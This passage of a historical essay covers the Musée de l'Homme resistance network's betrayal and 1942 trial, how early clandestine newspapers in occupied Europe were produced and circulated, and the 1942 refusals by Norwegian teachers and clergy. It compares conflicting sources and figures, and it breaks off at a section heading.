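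Fabrice Grenard argues that the early resisters were more unprepared than reckless. They had jobs, families and ration cards in their own names, and no organisation could have fed or housed them if they had disappeared. Staying at work also gave them cover. Vildé could travel around France by claiming to be visiting libraries. The Communist Party had long experience of clandestine work, and when it rebuilt itself underground that autumn, each ordinary member was supposed to know only two others. At the museum, by contrast, the same people wrote the newspaper, hid the fugitives and handled the maps, so one arrest could expose all three activities.

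The Germans first struck the network in January 1941, when they arrested Nordmann for distributing *Résistance*. In February, two Russian émigrés on the museum's staff, both recruited by Rivet, denounced their colleagues. Rivet, whom Vichy had dismissed the previous November, received a warning and left for Colombia hours before the Gestapo came to the museum to look for the Saint-Nazaire plans. They did not find the plans, but they questioned dozens of employees and arrested Lewitsky and Oddon. The ministry dates these two arrests to 10 February, while Grenard dates them to the 12th.

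Vildé was in the south, where he had spent two months travelling between Lyon, Marseille, Toulouse and Clermont-Ferrand looking for recruits. When he heard about Lewitsky, he decided to return to Paris. Aveline, who had fled to Lyon, recalled in 1944 that he and others had begged Vildé on the station platform to put off such a mad trip. On 26 March the Germans arrested Vildé in Paris, where he was to collect forged identity papers at a café on the Place de la Bastille for the members of his group, who were finally about to go underground.

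The museum employees who denounced the group could report only what they had seen at work. Albert Gaveau, a Frenchman paid by the Germans, did more damage because he had joined the group and won its trust. A French court tried him after the war, and the trial records are one of Hogenhuis's main sources for the betrayal.

René Sénéchal, an 18-year-old courier whom the others called "the Kid", also disappeared in March. Humbert could have fled to the south but would not leave her mother, and the Gestapo came for her in mid-April. They searched the flat, even the inside of the extending dining table. They found an unfinished front page of *Résistance* but missed the file of 400 names under the stair carpet between two floors. If they had found it, the trial could have been many times larger.

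### What they thought their chances were

The members had to judge whether Germany could be beaten, whether their own work would help and whether they would survive it. Humbert was most confident that Germany could be beaten. Late in December 1940 she called on a former official of the left-wing Popular Front government, hoping to recruit him, with a hundred copies of *Résistance* in her briefcase. He kept talking about his grandchildren until she pressed him, then replied that victory was a utopia, that de Gaulle was mad and that he supported Pétain. She wrote afterward that the coming Fourth Republic would know what to do with people like him.

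She expected much less of the group's own efforts. In an August entry quoted in Suffolk Student Projects' *Keeping Our Sanity*, she had written that she had few illusions about their practical effects, but that "simply keeping our sanity will be a success of a kind". She joked that they were like excited students, though most were past 40.

Humbert does not seem to have expected to be caught. A month before her arrest, when Lewitsky and Oddon were already in prison, she asked why anyone would be interested in her, since she had done so little and been so careful.

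Humbert's diary is better evidence for the months before her arrest than for those after it. The New York Sun's *Agnès Humbert's Wartime Diary 'Résistance'* points out that she wrote all the entries covering the period after April 1941 from memory, once the war was over. Her account of laughing at an interrogator who threatened her with a revolver may therefore owe something to the mood of the Liberation. She also went back over the earlier entries before publishing them in 1946, so they may show a little more certainty about victory than she felt at the time.

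*Journal et lettres de prison* (Vildé, 1997) includes the journal Vildé kept at Fresnes, south of Paris, from June 1941 to January 1942. He expected to die and struggled towards detachment. In October 1941, three months before the trial, he declared in a passage quoted by Miller that he loved life but was not afraid of death. He thought a firing squad would in a way be "the logical conclusion" to his life. By then he was no longer estimating his chances, and nothing in the passage suggests that he regretted going back to Paris.

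### The trial

The trial opened on 8 January 1942 before a German military court under Captain Ernst Roskothen. Defrance counts 17 accused, but the ministry names 19 and gives the verdict on each.

| Verdict | Accused |
|---|---|
| Death, by firing squad | Vildé, Lewitsky, Nordmann, Sénéchal, Pierre Walter, Georges Ithier, Jules Andrieu |
| Death, commuted to deportation | Oddon, Leleu, Alice Simmonet |
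| Five years' imprisonment in Germany | Humbert, Émile Muller |
| Three years' imprisonment | Jean-Paul Carrier |
| Six months' imprisonment | Élisabeth de la Bourdonnaye |
| Acquittal or discharge | Jubineau, Jacqueline Bordelet, Daniel Héricault, René-Georges Étienne, Henri Simmonet |

The writers Paul Valéry, François Mauriac and Georges Duhamel tried to intervene for the condemned, without success. On 23 February 1942 a firing squad shot the seven men at Mont-Valérien, a fort just outside Paris. According to Aveline, Vildé asked to die last. Humbert later noted how many of the dead had foreign origins. Vildé and Lewitsky were Russian, Walter had German parents and Ithier came from Panama. She wrote that people said they had died for France, and that she thought they had died for France *as well*.

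Roskothen, the judge, praised the accused for their integrity and their loyalty to France. After the war 26 resisters, including Humbert, petitioned for his release. Moorehead reports that Humbert thought he had been fair and courteous. Although he had sentenced her to forced labour, she dedicated her book to him and wrote that she bore him no resentment. She had spent much of the intervening time in a rayon factory at Krefeld, where acid fumes burned the prisoners and at times blinded them. Oddon was held in several prisons before the Germans sent her in 1944 to the Ravensbrück concentration camp, which she survived.

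### What the network gained and lost

The network achieved little militarily. It helped some soldiers and airmen to leave, though nobody has an exact figure. The Saint-Nazaire plans reached Britain, and British forces attacked the port in 1942, but the British were also photographing it from the air, so it is hard to tell how much the plans added. A young communist, Pierre Georges, shot a German naval cadet dead in the Métro in August 1941. Miller wrongly credits the group with this killing, but most of the group's leaders were in prison by then.

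The newspaper lasted three months. Smithsonian magazine credits the group with showing French people that they could oppose the Nazis, but only those who knew of the group could have learned this from it, and the newspaper's readers seem to have been mostly educated Parisians.

The Germans executed seven members of the network and deported several more, and Rivet went into exile. Others died later. The Germans broke up the Hauet and La Rochère groups in July 1941. Tillion kept the intelligence work going until another betrayal led to her arrest on 13 August 1942, and the Germans sent her to Ravensbrück.

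Better security would probably have saved some of the network's members, but its losses were not unusual. Grenard finds that almost every attempt to start an underground newspaper in the occupied zone that winter ended quickly with the arrest of those behind it. Groups lasted longer in the south, where there were no German police until November 1942 and Vichy concentrated on communists. According to Chemins de mémoire's *The Resistance Movements*, later movements divided their work into separate branches for propaganda, false papers and escapes, so that an arrest in one was less likely to bring down the others.

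Blanc, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, judged that the museum group "fed and watered the Resistance to come". The strongest evidence for this is what those who escaped or survived did later. Most of the remaining members joined an intelligence network called Manipule and then Ceux de la Résistance, one of the larger movements in the occupied zone. After a spell in prison, Cassou kept resisting in Toulouse, where he nearly died on the day the city was liberated. Some of these people would surely have resisted without Vildé, since several of the circles had formed before he found them, but they came to know one another through him.

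## What did the first underground newspapers do?

The museum group had an office duplicator for its paper, *Résistance*, but most people who started an illegal sheet in 1940 had less equipment. On 15 May, the day of the Dutch surrender, Bernardus IJzerdraat, a tapestry restorer living near Rotterdam, wrote out a chain letter by hand. He called it *Geuzenactie*, after the Geuzen, or Beggars, who had rebelled against Spain in the sixteenth century. He warned that the Germans would take the country's food and put its men to forced labour, and he promised that the Dutch would win back their freedom as their ancestors had. According to Harry Paape's history of IJzerdraat's group, in the Dutch digital library DBNL, he sent his youngest son to put a few copies through letterboxes in Schiedam and posted the rest to acquaintances around the country, chosen more or less at random.

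He wrote a second letter three days later. Soon he was producing three a week, and that summer he switched to a typed and duplicated sheet, *De Geus van 1940*, according to *The illegal press during World War II*, a guide from the KB, the Dutch national library.

### How people made a sheet

A typewriter with carbon paper produced perhaps half a dozen readable copies at a time. Christian Pineau, a trade unionist working in a Paris ministry, made seven copies of the first issue of his paper *Libération*. Makers therefore relied on readers to produce more copies. According to *La presse clandestine*, a booklet from the French defence ministry, early sheets often ended with a request to copy them and pass them on. People formed chains to copy out these texts and the speeches on London radio, and some used a child's toy printing set.

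A stencil duplicator was much faster. The typist removed the ribbon and struck the keys directly onto a waxed sheet, cutting each letter through the wax. The stencil then went onto an inked drum, and turning a handle pressed ink through the letters onto one page after another. One stencil could make several hundred copies before it tore. Many offices, schools and parish halls had a duplicator, so people with desk jobs were well placed to start a paper.

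On 17 October 1940 the Paris prefect of police forbade manufacturers and wholesalers to sell duplicators, or paper suitable for leaflets, without a police permit. Resisters producing newspapers then bought paper on the black market at very high prices, stole it from their offices or ordered it through invented companies. Some had friends in the book trade who gave them part of their own stock. Most paid for everything out of their own pockets, and a newspaper could miss an issue because its editor had run out of money.

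Producing thousands of copies required a printing press. From October 1940, Raymond Deiss, a Parisian music publisher, wrote *Pantagruel* and printed it himself on his own press. Editors without a press had to find a willing printer. Typesetters composed the text at home or secretly at work, someone carried the lead type to the press, and a few people ran the machine at night, hoping nobody would hear it. Then they broke up the type and melted the plates.

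### Passing it on, and the penalties

When print runs were small, people left copies in letterboxes or posted them. In *Under Gestapo's Nose*, a newspaper report of May 1941, Stone says that Deiss took addresses from street and telephone directories. Posting to strangers protected the sender, whom they could not name to the police, but some of those strangers would certainly have supported Pétain. Passing copies between friends was more reliable, but the police could trace them from one friend to the next. Jean-Pierre Lévy, the artillery lieutenant who had noticed his comrades' relief at the armistice, now worked for a weaving firm. According to Grenard, he distributed the Lyon paper *Le Franc-Tireur* on his business trips through the southern zone.

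In France, the police suspected anyone caught with a single leaflet and treated anyone with several as guilty. Stone reported that a German court-martial had sentenced two chemists, one in Paris and one in Versailles, to lifelong penal servitude for circulating hostile leaflets. Printers could not easily deny their part, because the evidence was in their workshops. The Dutch writer Sjoerd Leiker lists several whom the Germans shot, including Gertenbach, who printed *Het Parool*, and Bakker of Amsterdam, who died with four of his employees.

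The best overall figures come from Belgium and cover the whole war. *Clandestine Press in World War II*, a survey from CegeSoma, the country's war research centre, estimates that several tens of thousands of people wrote, printed or distributed clandestine papers, and that German repression killed at least 1,650 of them. If 30,000 people took part, about one in 18 died. Nobody could have known the danger in the summer of 1940, when the occupiers had not yet shown how they would punish clandestine publishing.

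| Sheet | First issue | Maker | Early copies | What became of the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Biuletyn Informacyjny*, Warsaw | 5 November 1939 | Aleksander Kamiński, a scout leader | Duplicated weekly; tens of thousands later in the war | Survived |
| *Geuzenactie*, near Rotterdam | 15 May 1940 | Bernardus IJzerdraat | A few handwritten letters | The Germans shot him in March 1941 |
| *Conseils à l'occupé*, Paris | July 1940 | Jean Texcier | Typed, then spread as leaflets | Survived |
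| *La Libre Belgique*, Brussels | Summer 1940 | Several small groups, one using the name "Peter Pan" | Usually 100 to 1,000 for a Belgian paper | Varied |
| *Nieuwsbrief van Pieter 't Hoen*, Amsterdam | 25 July 1940 | Frans Goedhart, a journalist | A few hundred | Sentenced to death in 1942; escaped in 1943 |
| *Pantagruel*, Paris | October 1940 | Raymond Deiss | Printed; scarce paper limited the run | Arrested in October 1941; beheaded in Cologne in August 1943 |
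| *Libération*, Paris | 1 December 1940 | Christian Pineau | Seven | Sent to Buchenwald in 1943; survived |

These makers are the famous ones, so their fates are a poor guide to what usually happened to people who produced underground papers. IJzerdraat's group, the Geuzen, shows how quickly the makers of a paper could move on to more dangerous work. They collected military information and, according to the DBNL history, took in almost anyone who seemed a decent lad and disliked the Germans, without seeing that each new member added to the danger. At his trial, IJzerdraat insisted that he had only been a liaison officer for higher leaders, including a "De Boer" from Bergen. According to the same history, the presiding judge saw through the story and lost his temper. The Germans shot 15 of the Geuzen on 13 March 1941.

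### What the editors argued

Jean Texcier, a socialist journalist who had a post in the trade ministry, wrote his anonymous *Conseils à l'occupé* ("Advice to the Occupied") for Bastille Day 1940. In the extracts translated in Facing History & Ourselves' *Advice for German-Occupied Nations*, he reminded Parisians that the Germans with cameras in front of Notre-Dame "are not tourists". He did not ask his readers to fight, but to be correct with the Germans and never go out of their way to help them. If a German asked for a light, they should hold out their cigarette, because, he reasoned, nobody refuses that even to a mortal enemy. If one spoke to them in German, they should show that they did not understand and walk on. He told those who complained about the 11 p.m. curfew that it gave them time to listen to English radio. People pushed the leaflets under doors and left them on café chairs.

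A group of young Poles wrote similar but much harsher advice at about the same time. They told Poles to answer every question in Polish, never to show a German the way unless it was the wrong way, and to avoid laughing in the street in case they ended up in a propaganda film. Texcier's Parisians could still be polite, but the young Poles told their readers to restrain their natural courtesy. The difference fits the way Germany ruled the two countries, which also affected what a paper was for. The Germans had confiscated radio sets in occupied Poland, so for many readers Kamiński's *Biuletyn Informacyjny* was the only source of war news outside German control. Kamiński also used it to explain how to carry out small acts of sabotage, such as painting slogans.

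Deiss was surprisingly moderate. In the third issue of *Pantagruel*, from October 1940, he wrote that France had lost the war and that the wise policy was "a loyal collaboration, but not a cordial collaboration". He accepted the armistice but would not insult Britain or condemn de Gaulle, and he attacked Pierre Laval, Vichy's leading advocate of a closer partnership with Germany, for trying to turn France against its ally. He took his slogan from a recent broadcast in which Churchill asked the French not to hinder Britain if they could not aid it. He may have been cautious in case the police caught him, but he probably meant what he wrote, since many French people that autumn wanted Britain to win and still respected the armistice. De Gaulle's propaganda staff did not hear of *Pantagruel* until someone from France brought them a copy.

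In the Netherlands, Frans Goedhart wrote a newsletter under the pen name Pieter 't Hoen, borrowed from an eighteenth-century Dutch journalist. Early in 1941 it became *Het Parool*, with more editors. They wanted to encourage resistance to every Nazi measure. They also opposed the former prime minister Colijn and the Nederlandse Unie, according to Nijssen's bachelor's thesis, *Propaganda of De Waarheid* (2015), which draws on the standard Dutch catalogue of illegal papers. Colijn had published and openly sold, under his own name, his argument that resistance was pointless, but anyone who wanted to answer him in print had to do so illegally.

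The communists, writing while Germany and the Soviet Union were still partners, saw the war differently. DBNL's *Illegale krant 'De Waarheid' verschijnt* describes the first issue of their Dutch paper, *De Waarheid*, eight stencilled pages dated 23 November 1940. The issue blamed the war on the big capitalists and promised that workers and the rural poor would end both the war and capitalism.

Belgian editors had a model in *La Libre Belgique* from the previous occupation. CegeSoma finds that French-speaking middle-class people close to veterans' circles started many of the first papers, usually within a family or a small group, and that they avoided party politics. The first issue of *Patrie*, a duplicated sheet from November 1940, gives a good idea of the tone. Its masthead describes it as patriotic, reactionary and irregular, published with the help of occupation authorities disgusted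 by the dullness of the local press. It defines "Fritz" as the only product containing fat still available without ration stamps. The longest article goes through German decrees on taxes, food, foreign trade, banks and railways to show that "national reconstruction" meant supplying Germany. *Patrie* also quoted the Hague Convention's ban on collective punishment beside the news that the Germans had fined the districts of Liège and Verviers three million francs.

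### How many copies

According to the French defence ministry booklet, the clandestine press in 1940 consisted of a few sheets in a few copies. The booklet estimates that the press as a whole had reached 100,000 copies by early 1941 and passed two million in 1944. Another *Libération*, unconnected with Pineau's, began in the southern zone in July 1941 with a first issue of 10,000 copies, according to Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Libération -zone Sud n°1, juillet 1941*.

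National catalogues mostly count titles for the whole war, which makes the early press look larger than it was. France had more than 1,000 titles and Belgium about 675. For the Netherlands, *De Ondergrondse Pers 1940-1945* (PDF, Wikimedia Commons, 2014) reports that Lydia Winkel's catalogue listed 1,176 and that the 1989 edition raised the total to nearly 1,300, including some pamphlets. Many titles lasted only a few issues. In Belgium about twenty kept going throughout the occupation, and most came out once a month at best. Deiss hoped to publish weekly, but he managed only three issues by the end of October 1940 and 13 more in the year before his arrest.

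### What a paper could change

These papers could not affect whether Germany won, but they could correct the many false reports in the censored press. To counter the claim that the Royal Air Force bombed at random, *Patrie* listed dates and places, and its list included an Italian aircraft that German guns had shot down by mistake. Such local facts were valuable because London often lacked them. In the official Dutch history, *Het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden in de Tweede Wereldoorlog*, De Jong (1972) judges that the radio's news about the occupied country was usually late and scarce and sometimes unreliable. Over the years, illegal editors found informants inside the ministries and covered the country better than the radio did.

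The papers' corrections were sometimes wrong. *Patrie* reported that the British had sunk three Italian warships off Malta without losing a man, though about a dozen sailors had died aboard the cruiser *Ajax*. It also joked that Saint Peter had sent thousands of drowned Germans back to earth, drawing on a rumour of a failed invasion of England that never took place. According to the DBNL history, *De Geus van 1940* was fierce and often printed unchecked claims. The historian Olivier Wieviorka, as summarised by Nijssen, found that French editors overstated German losses and reported that Hitler was gravely ill, especially while Germany was winning. These stories may have cheered readers up, but they also misled them about how long the war would last.

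A Parisian who doubted in July 1940 that Britain would survive could still follow rules of conduct, such as ignoring a German's question, and could start that same day. City of Paris' *Advice to the Occupied* records that Maurice Schumann read extracts from the leaflet on the BBC, so Texcier's advice also reached people who never saw it in print. It is hard to measure how many people followed it. Rudeness to Germans would have been common without the leaflet, but Texcier gave people a reason to think of it as a policy.

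Papers also drew people into resistance, often before anyone had read an issue. An editor needed a typist, a supply of paper and someone with a reason to travel, and people who had taken risks together could go on to hide airmen or collect intelligence. CegeSoma traces several Belgian movements back to such groups. Recruiting readers was slower because an anonymous paper could not safely print an address.

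A leaflet could sometimes set off mass action if people were already angry. In February 1941, after the Germans had rounded up several hundred Jewish men in the streets of Amsterdam, Dutch communists used a leaflet to call a strike and announce when it would start. Much of the city stopped work. Nijssen gives the underground press a large share of the credit, but many Amsterdammers had seen or heard of the round-ups for themselves, and party members also argued for the strike at their workplaces.

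The most important effect claimed for the early papers is that they showed isolated readers that others thought as they did. This would have mattered because, as De Jong explains, with censored newspapers and no free meetings, people knew very little about what was happening outside their own circle. Agnès Humbert, of the museum group, wrote in her diary that Texcier's advice had proved to her that she was not alone. A typed page could be important to people who would act only when they knew that others were acting.

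Very few people could have had Humbert's experience in 1940. De Jong notes that far from everyone in the Netherlands got hold of illegal papers, and CegeSoma concludes that most Belgians rarely had access to them. In France, there were 100,000 copies for some 40 million people in early 1941. If ten people read each copy and nobody saw two, the clandestine press reached 2.5 per cent of the population, but the same people probably read several papers, which would make the share smaller. Readers also tended to be people whom a friend already trusted with a copy. Humbert was looking for companions when she read Texcier.

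Readers also could not tell how many people produced a paper. Pineau wrote most of the early *Libération* alone and signed his articles with different invented names, so that one man with a typewriter looked like an editorial team. Deiss printed a notice on every issue of *Pantagruel* telling readers that it was not a British leaflet, presumably because they suspected it was. Later in the war the Germans put out fake clandestine papers, and in August 1942 *Combat*, one of the main southern papers, had to warn its readers about them.

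## Why did Norway's teachers and clergy refuse almost as whole professions?

Unlike the people who typed and copied the first underground newspapers, Norway's teachers and priests could tell in 1942 how many others agreed with them. In February most of the country's schoolteachers sent the authorities the same short statement refusing to join a Nazi teachers' union, and at Easter more than nine in ten Lutheran priests resigned from state service. By then the United States was in the war and Germany no longer looked certain to win. But both professions had started to refuse in the winter of 1940–41, when the outlook was much worse, and had been organising since.

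### The first refusals, 1940–41

Norwegian leaders at first sought a compromise with the occupiers. In the summer of 1940 their negotiators were willing to give up the king and the exiled government to keep the country's democratic institutions. They must have thought that Germany had a fairly good chance of winning, according to a historian in a University of Oslo article. Terboven's decree of 25 September, which deposed the king, ended any hope of a compromise.

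Terboven's decree made it easier to refuse. *Navigating troubled waters* (Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen, 2021), which compares Norway's teachers, police and civil servants, explains that the decree plainly broke the Hague Convention of 1907. The convention obliges an occupier to respect a country's laws as far as possible, and the Germans could no longer appeal to it when they wanted obedience. Tore Gjelsvik, a resistance organiser, said that Terboven had "cleared the air". Norway's Supreme Court judges took the same view of the law and resigned together in December 1940, after Terboven had denied them any right to review his decrees. In France, by contrast, anyone who disobeyed Vichy defied a French government that parliament had voted into power.

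The teachers faced their first demand on 20 November 1940, when the ministry for church and education issued a circular asking every teacher to declare loyalty to the new regime. The teachers' associations told their members to follow their consciences, and Hetland and colleagues report that huge numbers refused, though they give no count. They stress that Germany was still victorious on all fronts. That overlooks the air battle over Britain, but nobody in Norway could reasonably have expected Germany to be defeated soon. Haakon Holmboe, a teacher in the small town of Hamar, remembered discussions that autumn about how Norwegians could keep their way of life if the Germans stayed for 30 or 40 years.

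Holmboe told his story to the American peace researcher Gene Sharp, who published it in 1958 as *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*, the most detailed first-hand account in English. It needs checking against historians' work, because Sharp wrote for a pacifist newspaper and wanted to show that unarmed resistance worked, and Holmboe was remembering events from 16 years earlier. But Holmboe was not a pacifist, and he admitted a good deal that did not suit Sharp's argument. He said, for example, that in the summer of 1940 nobody felt "Now we are going to resist", and that the Germans easily found Norwegian labourers, even to build military installations.

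The Lutheran Church of Norway was a state church to which 96 per cent of the population belonged, and its leading figure was Eivind Berggrav, the bishop of Oslo. In October 1940 he and seven others formed a private council, Kristent Samråd, which brought bishops and priests together with leaders of the conservative lay movement, who had long distrusted the church's liberal theologians. Shortly before Christmas the NS police ministry abolished the clergy's right to keep parishioners' confidences. According to *The Bishop and the Quisling*, Time's wartime profile of Berggrav, the church's seven bishops wrote to the church minister, Ragnar Skancke, to protest against the loss of this right, the violence of the party's storm troopers and the forcing out of the Supreme Court, and to ask whether Norway was still a Christian state.

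Unsatisfied with the reply, the bishops turned their complaints into a pastoral letter for priests to read aloud on Sunday 9 February 1941. The church printed 50,000 copies. The Gestapo began seizing them the day before, but 36,000 had already gone out (Torleiv Austad, *Nasjonal ungdomstjeneste*, 2022).

In May 1941, 43 national associations, including trade unions and professional bodies, sent Terboven a joint letter protesting against the NS's interference in public life. In June his police arrested several signatories, and he dissolved some of the associations and put NS men in charge of others. Most members left. According to DigitaltMuseum, the online catalogue of Norway's museums, most teachers left their associations during 1941 and set up illegal networks instead.

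Holmboe became the resistance contact for a large rural district that autumn. He had to find one reliable person in each occupation, and these people were not to know one another, so that anyone the Gestapo tortured would have little to reveal. Around the New Year the networks gained a central secretariat, the Coordination Committee, which covered primary teachers, secondary teachers, priests, doctors, lawyers and engineers. The exiled government gave the networks little help in deciding what to refuse. In a July 1941 BBC talk, its justice minister, Terje Wold, told public servants never to become a tool of the Germans, but conceded that they would have to endure "a certain connection" with them.

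### The teachers' letters

Hitler allowed Quisling to become head of government on 1 February 1942. At its first meeting, on 5 February, the new cabinet passed two laws. One required every boy and girl between 10 and 18 to serve in the NS youth organisation, which then had fewer than 6,000 members. The children would wear its uniform, sing its songs and learn its racial doctrine. The other made every schoolteacher a member of a new union, the Lærersamband, under Orvar Sæther, a leader of the NS storm troopers. Quisling also intended the union to be the first part of a corporate state, in which representatives of the occupations would replace parliament.

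Einar Høigård, a young education researcher who became the teachers' main organiser, had drawn up four points on which no teacher should give way. Teachers should refuse to join the NS or declare loyalty to it, refuse to allow its propaganda in school, ignore orders from anyone without proper authority over schools, and take no part in its youth organisation. Holmboe recalled that the points circulated in December and January, while Austad writes that Høigård presented them at a secret meeting on 14 February. Either way, the teachers had agreed on what they would refuse before most of them knew exactly what Quisling would demand.

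The organisers feared that if teachers accepted membership, they would never find a clearer point at which to stop. They wrote a statement for each teacher to copy out, sign and post on 20 February. A friend passed Holmboe the text in a matchbox at Hamar station and left on the next train. In the statement, the teacher declared that educating young people along the lines of the NS youth service was against his or her conscience. Because the union's leader had said that members must do so, and had made other demands that conflicted with a teacher's conditions of employment, the teacher concluded, "I cannot regard myself as a member of the new teachers' organisation."

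The letter's wording made signing easier because it concerned only the teacher's own work and did not mention Germany, the king or the war. The organisers rejected a plan for each district to post its letters together, which would have let everyone see that colleagues had written too. Each teacher therefore had to trust the others. One nervous man in the mountains telephoned Holmboe, on a line that the police were probably tapping, to make sure everyone else was going to write. Holmboe would have called 4,000 or 5,000 letters a success, and at least 8,000 arrived.

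### Closed schools and the parents' protest

On 23 February Quisling announced that he would treat any teacher who did not withdraw by 1 March as having resigned. Very few withdrew. The ministry could not replace so many people, so it closed the schools for a month, claiming a shortage of fuel. Norway heated with wood, which was plentiful, and people all over the country offered to supply some. The official newspapers had printed nothing about the letters, but the "fuel holiday" made parents ask what was going on. Some teachers gave lessons in private homes. Most teachers had already been paying 2 per cent of their salaries into a resistance fund, which could now support colleagues who lost their pay.

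The sisters Helga Stene, a secondary-school teacher, and Aasta Stene, a university lecturer, organised the parents through women's associations that had gone underground. They drafted a one-sentence letter for each parent to send, objecting to the youth service on grounds of conscience. Hairdressers, dairy-shop assistants, midwives, nurses and the wives of priests and doctors passed on the text, and parents posted their letters on 6 March.

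Estimates of the number of letters vary widely. Austad puts it at nearly 300,000. *Lärarprotester 1942*, an unsigned Swedish classroom handout, gives 200,000 to 300,000, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College, gives 200,000. Holmboe spoke only of tens of thousands, from somewhat less than a tenth of parents. In a country of about three million, 300,000 letters would have come from a very large share of the families with school-age children. That is possible, since several members of a household may have written, but the lower estimates deserve more weight than they usually get, and even 50,000 signed letters would have been a large number under an occupation.

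### The arrests and the retreat

Terboven had until then shown less interest in schools than in almost any other part of the state. But the protests now threatened public order, and after meeting Quisling he had about 1,100 male teachers rounded up from 20 March. Ordinary Norwegian policemen made many of the arrests. The selection was haphazard. In one town the police telephoned a school to say they needed eight teachers, and the staff met to decide who should go, considering age, health and dependants.

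The Germans gathered 687 of the men at Jørstadmoen, a camp near Lillehammer, and on Good Friday began trying to break them. Each day the guards made them crawl and run through deep snow for several hours and shovel more of it in between, on 150 grams of bread and thin soup. The next day the interrogators questioned the 76 oldest men, aged 55 to 59. Their younger colleagues had told them that nobody would hold it against them if they gave in, but they all refused. When the treatment ended a week later, 32 of the 687 had withdrawn their protests.

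The teachers who were still free also had to decide whether to keep resisting. Rumours spread that the Gestapo would shoot ten of the prisoners, or one in every ten, if the rest did not submit. Most schools reopened on 8 April, and the ministry announced that anyone who came to work would automatically join the union. The teachers went back and told their classes that they were not members. Holmboe's wife, Lotte, also a teacher, visited a colleague who wanted to yield and told him that the prisoners' wives did not want him to. Holmboe said this impressed him more than anything else in the struggle, and he was glad the decision had not been his.

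On 12 April the Germans put 499 of the prisoners on a train to Trondheim. Farmers and schoolchildren came to the railway stations to bring them milk and sing. The Germans then put the prisoners on the coastal steamer *Skjerstad*, which had room for 100 passengers according to Sharp and 250 according to Austad. The voyage to Kirkenes, in the far north near the front with the Soviet Union, took 13 days. Another 147 men followed in May, for a total of 646, though the Swedish handout gives 641.

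The government gave way before the *Skjerstad* arrived. On 25 April the ministry announced in a face-saving circular that the union would be non-political and that schools would reopen everywhere. Quisling was still furious on 22 May, when he drove to a school at Stabekk, outside Oslo, shouted at the staff that they had destroyed everything for him, and arrested them too. From then on the union existed only on paper, and Hitler later told Quisling to drop the corporate state.

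The Germans kept the men unloading oil drums, food and ammunition at Kirkenes through the summer. Many slept in stables and others in cardboard huts. Olav Hole died in an accident on 6 May, and Alfred Lunde fell seriously ill in the camp and died in 1944. The better-documented accounts do not support the Global Nonviolent Action Database's reference to "a painful number" of deaths.

Accounts disagree about whether the prisoners eventually gave in. According to Holmboe, only about 150 sick men signed a paper agreeing to membership, after the others had met and advised them to, and the remaining 500 or so came home in September and November without signing anything. The Swedish handout puts the number of signatories at 147. Hetland and colleagues write that most of the arrested teachers signed a declaration that they had formally joined. Austad also writes that the Kirkenes men signed a statement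 that they could belong to an organisation that was no longer political. Hetland and colleagues cite the Norwegian research on this point, and Holmboe may have preferred to remember fewer signatures. By then signing no longer obliged anyone to teach Nazi doctrine, so the teachers had kept to the substance of their February letters either way.

### How many teachers refused?

The totals differ partly because sources use different figures for the number of teachers. Holmboe estimated 8,000 to 10,000 letters from 12,000 teachers, and Sharp brought that estimate into English. The Global Nonviolent Action Database repeats it, citing the Norwegian historian Magne Skodvin. *«Propaganda is rejected at school»* (Odini, 2021) gives 8,000 protesters, which matches the bottom of the range.

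Austad reports that a large majority of the 14,000 teachers signed and about 1,200 would not take part. The figure of 12,000 out of 14,000 in *Norwegian Teachers Resist Nazi Curriculum*, an American teaching resource from the Zinn Education Project, is probably the remaining 12,800 rounded down. That page also dates the arrests five days early and puts them at more than 1,300. The highest figure comes from five teachers who escaped to England and claimed in May 1942 that only 2 per cent of 15,000 were cooperating, as the newspaper report *Honour Fuehrer* records. They had an obvious reason to make the profession look united.

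| Source | Refused | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, from Holmboe | 8,000–10,000 | 12,000 | 67–83% |
| A count of letters common in later accounts | 11,000 | 14,000 | 79% |
| Zinn Education Project | 12,000 | 14,000 | 86% |
| Austad, if everyone else wrote | 12,800 | 14,000 | 91% |
| *Honour Fuehrer* | 14,700 | 15,000 | 98% |

Most of these figures can be reconciled. The Swedish handout puts the union's membership in April 1942 at about 1,100, so Austad's 1,200 were probably teachers who accepted membership, not everyone who failed to write. If 11,000 teachers wrote and 1,200 joined, some 1,800 did neither. Hetland and colleagues note that word of the protest did not reach every part of the country in time, and other teachers must have kept quiet. Probably about four in five teachers therefore openly refused, and about one in twelve accepted Quisling's union.

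### The Lutheran argument about obedience

Norway's priests were state officials in a church that had traditionally taught obedience to the state. They based this teaching on Romans 13:1, where Paul tells everyone to obey the governing authorities because all authority comes from God. On a simple reading, Christians in 1941 had to obey Terboven.

In the spring of 1941 Berggrav gave priests and congregations a lecture titled "When the coachman is mad: Luther on the duty of disobedience". He pointed to Romans 13:3, where Paul writes that rulers are not a terror to good conduct. Berggrav argued that Paul was describing a state that upholds the law, so his command to obey applied only to such a state. He used quotations from Luther to show that Christians have a right and a duty to disobey a state that tramples on basic justice. Austad calls this a conditional view of the state.

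The argument depended on the judgement that the NS regime was lawless. It held whoever was winning the war, since a state that broke the law would be just as unlawful after a German victory. The decree of September 1940 and the Supreme Court's resignation made that judgement easy to accept, even for priests who disliked politics.

Berggrav applied this reasoning to the youth service in a letter that all the bishops sent to the government on 14 February 1942. They wrote that God had established the bond between parents and children at the creation, so no state could dissolve it. Parents who had their children baptised had promised to bring them up as Christians, and the school law gave schools the task of helping them. Taking children from their parents would force the parents into "the ultimate act of conscience". Most priests read the letter from the pulpit, often to full churches. The Catholic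 bishop of Oslo, Jacob Mangers, supported the letter, although Terboven had warned him that, as a citizen of Luxembourg, he should stay out of Norwegian politics.

The ministry answered three days later with its own theological argument. Sigmund Feyling, a priest who ran its church department, cited Luther's commentary on the commandment to honour one's parents to argue that the state was the highest parent in a nation, with the greatest responsibility for every citizen, including children. Some German theologians took a similar view. The bishops asked the country's two theological faculties, one at the university and the other an independent conservative school, to assess the argument. Both rejected it within ten days, and every professor and lecturer in post signed. They agreed that Luther had derived the state's authority from that of parents, so the state could not use it to override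 parents.

Both faculties also appealed to the Lutheran doctrine of the two kingdoms, which holds that God rules outward matters such as law and bodily safety through the state, and matters of the soul through the church. German Lutherans had often taken this to mean that the church should leave politics alone. The Norwegians argued that a state which tried to shape children's beliefs had gone beyond its own realm, and that the church had a duty to object. The abstract of *Der Widerstand der Kirche*, a German-language study of the Norwegian church struggle, identifies this reading as the theological key to the declaration that the clergy adopted at Easter.

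### How the clergy resigned

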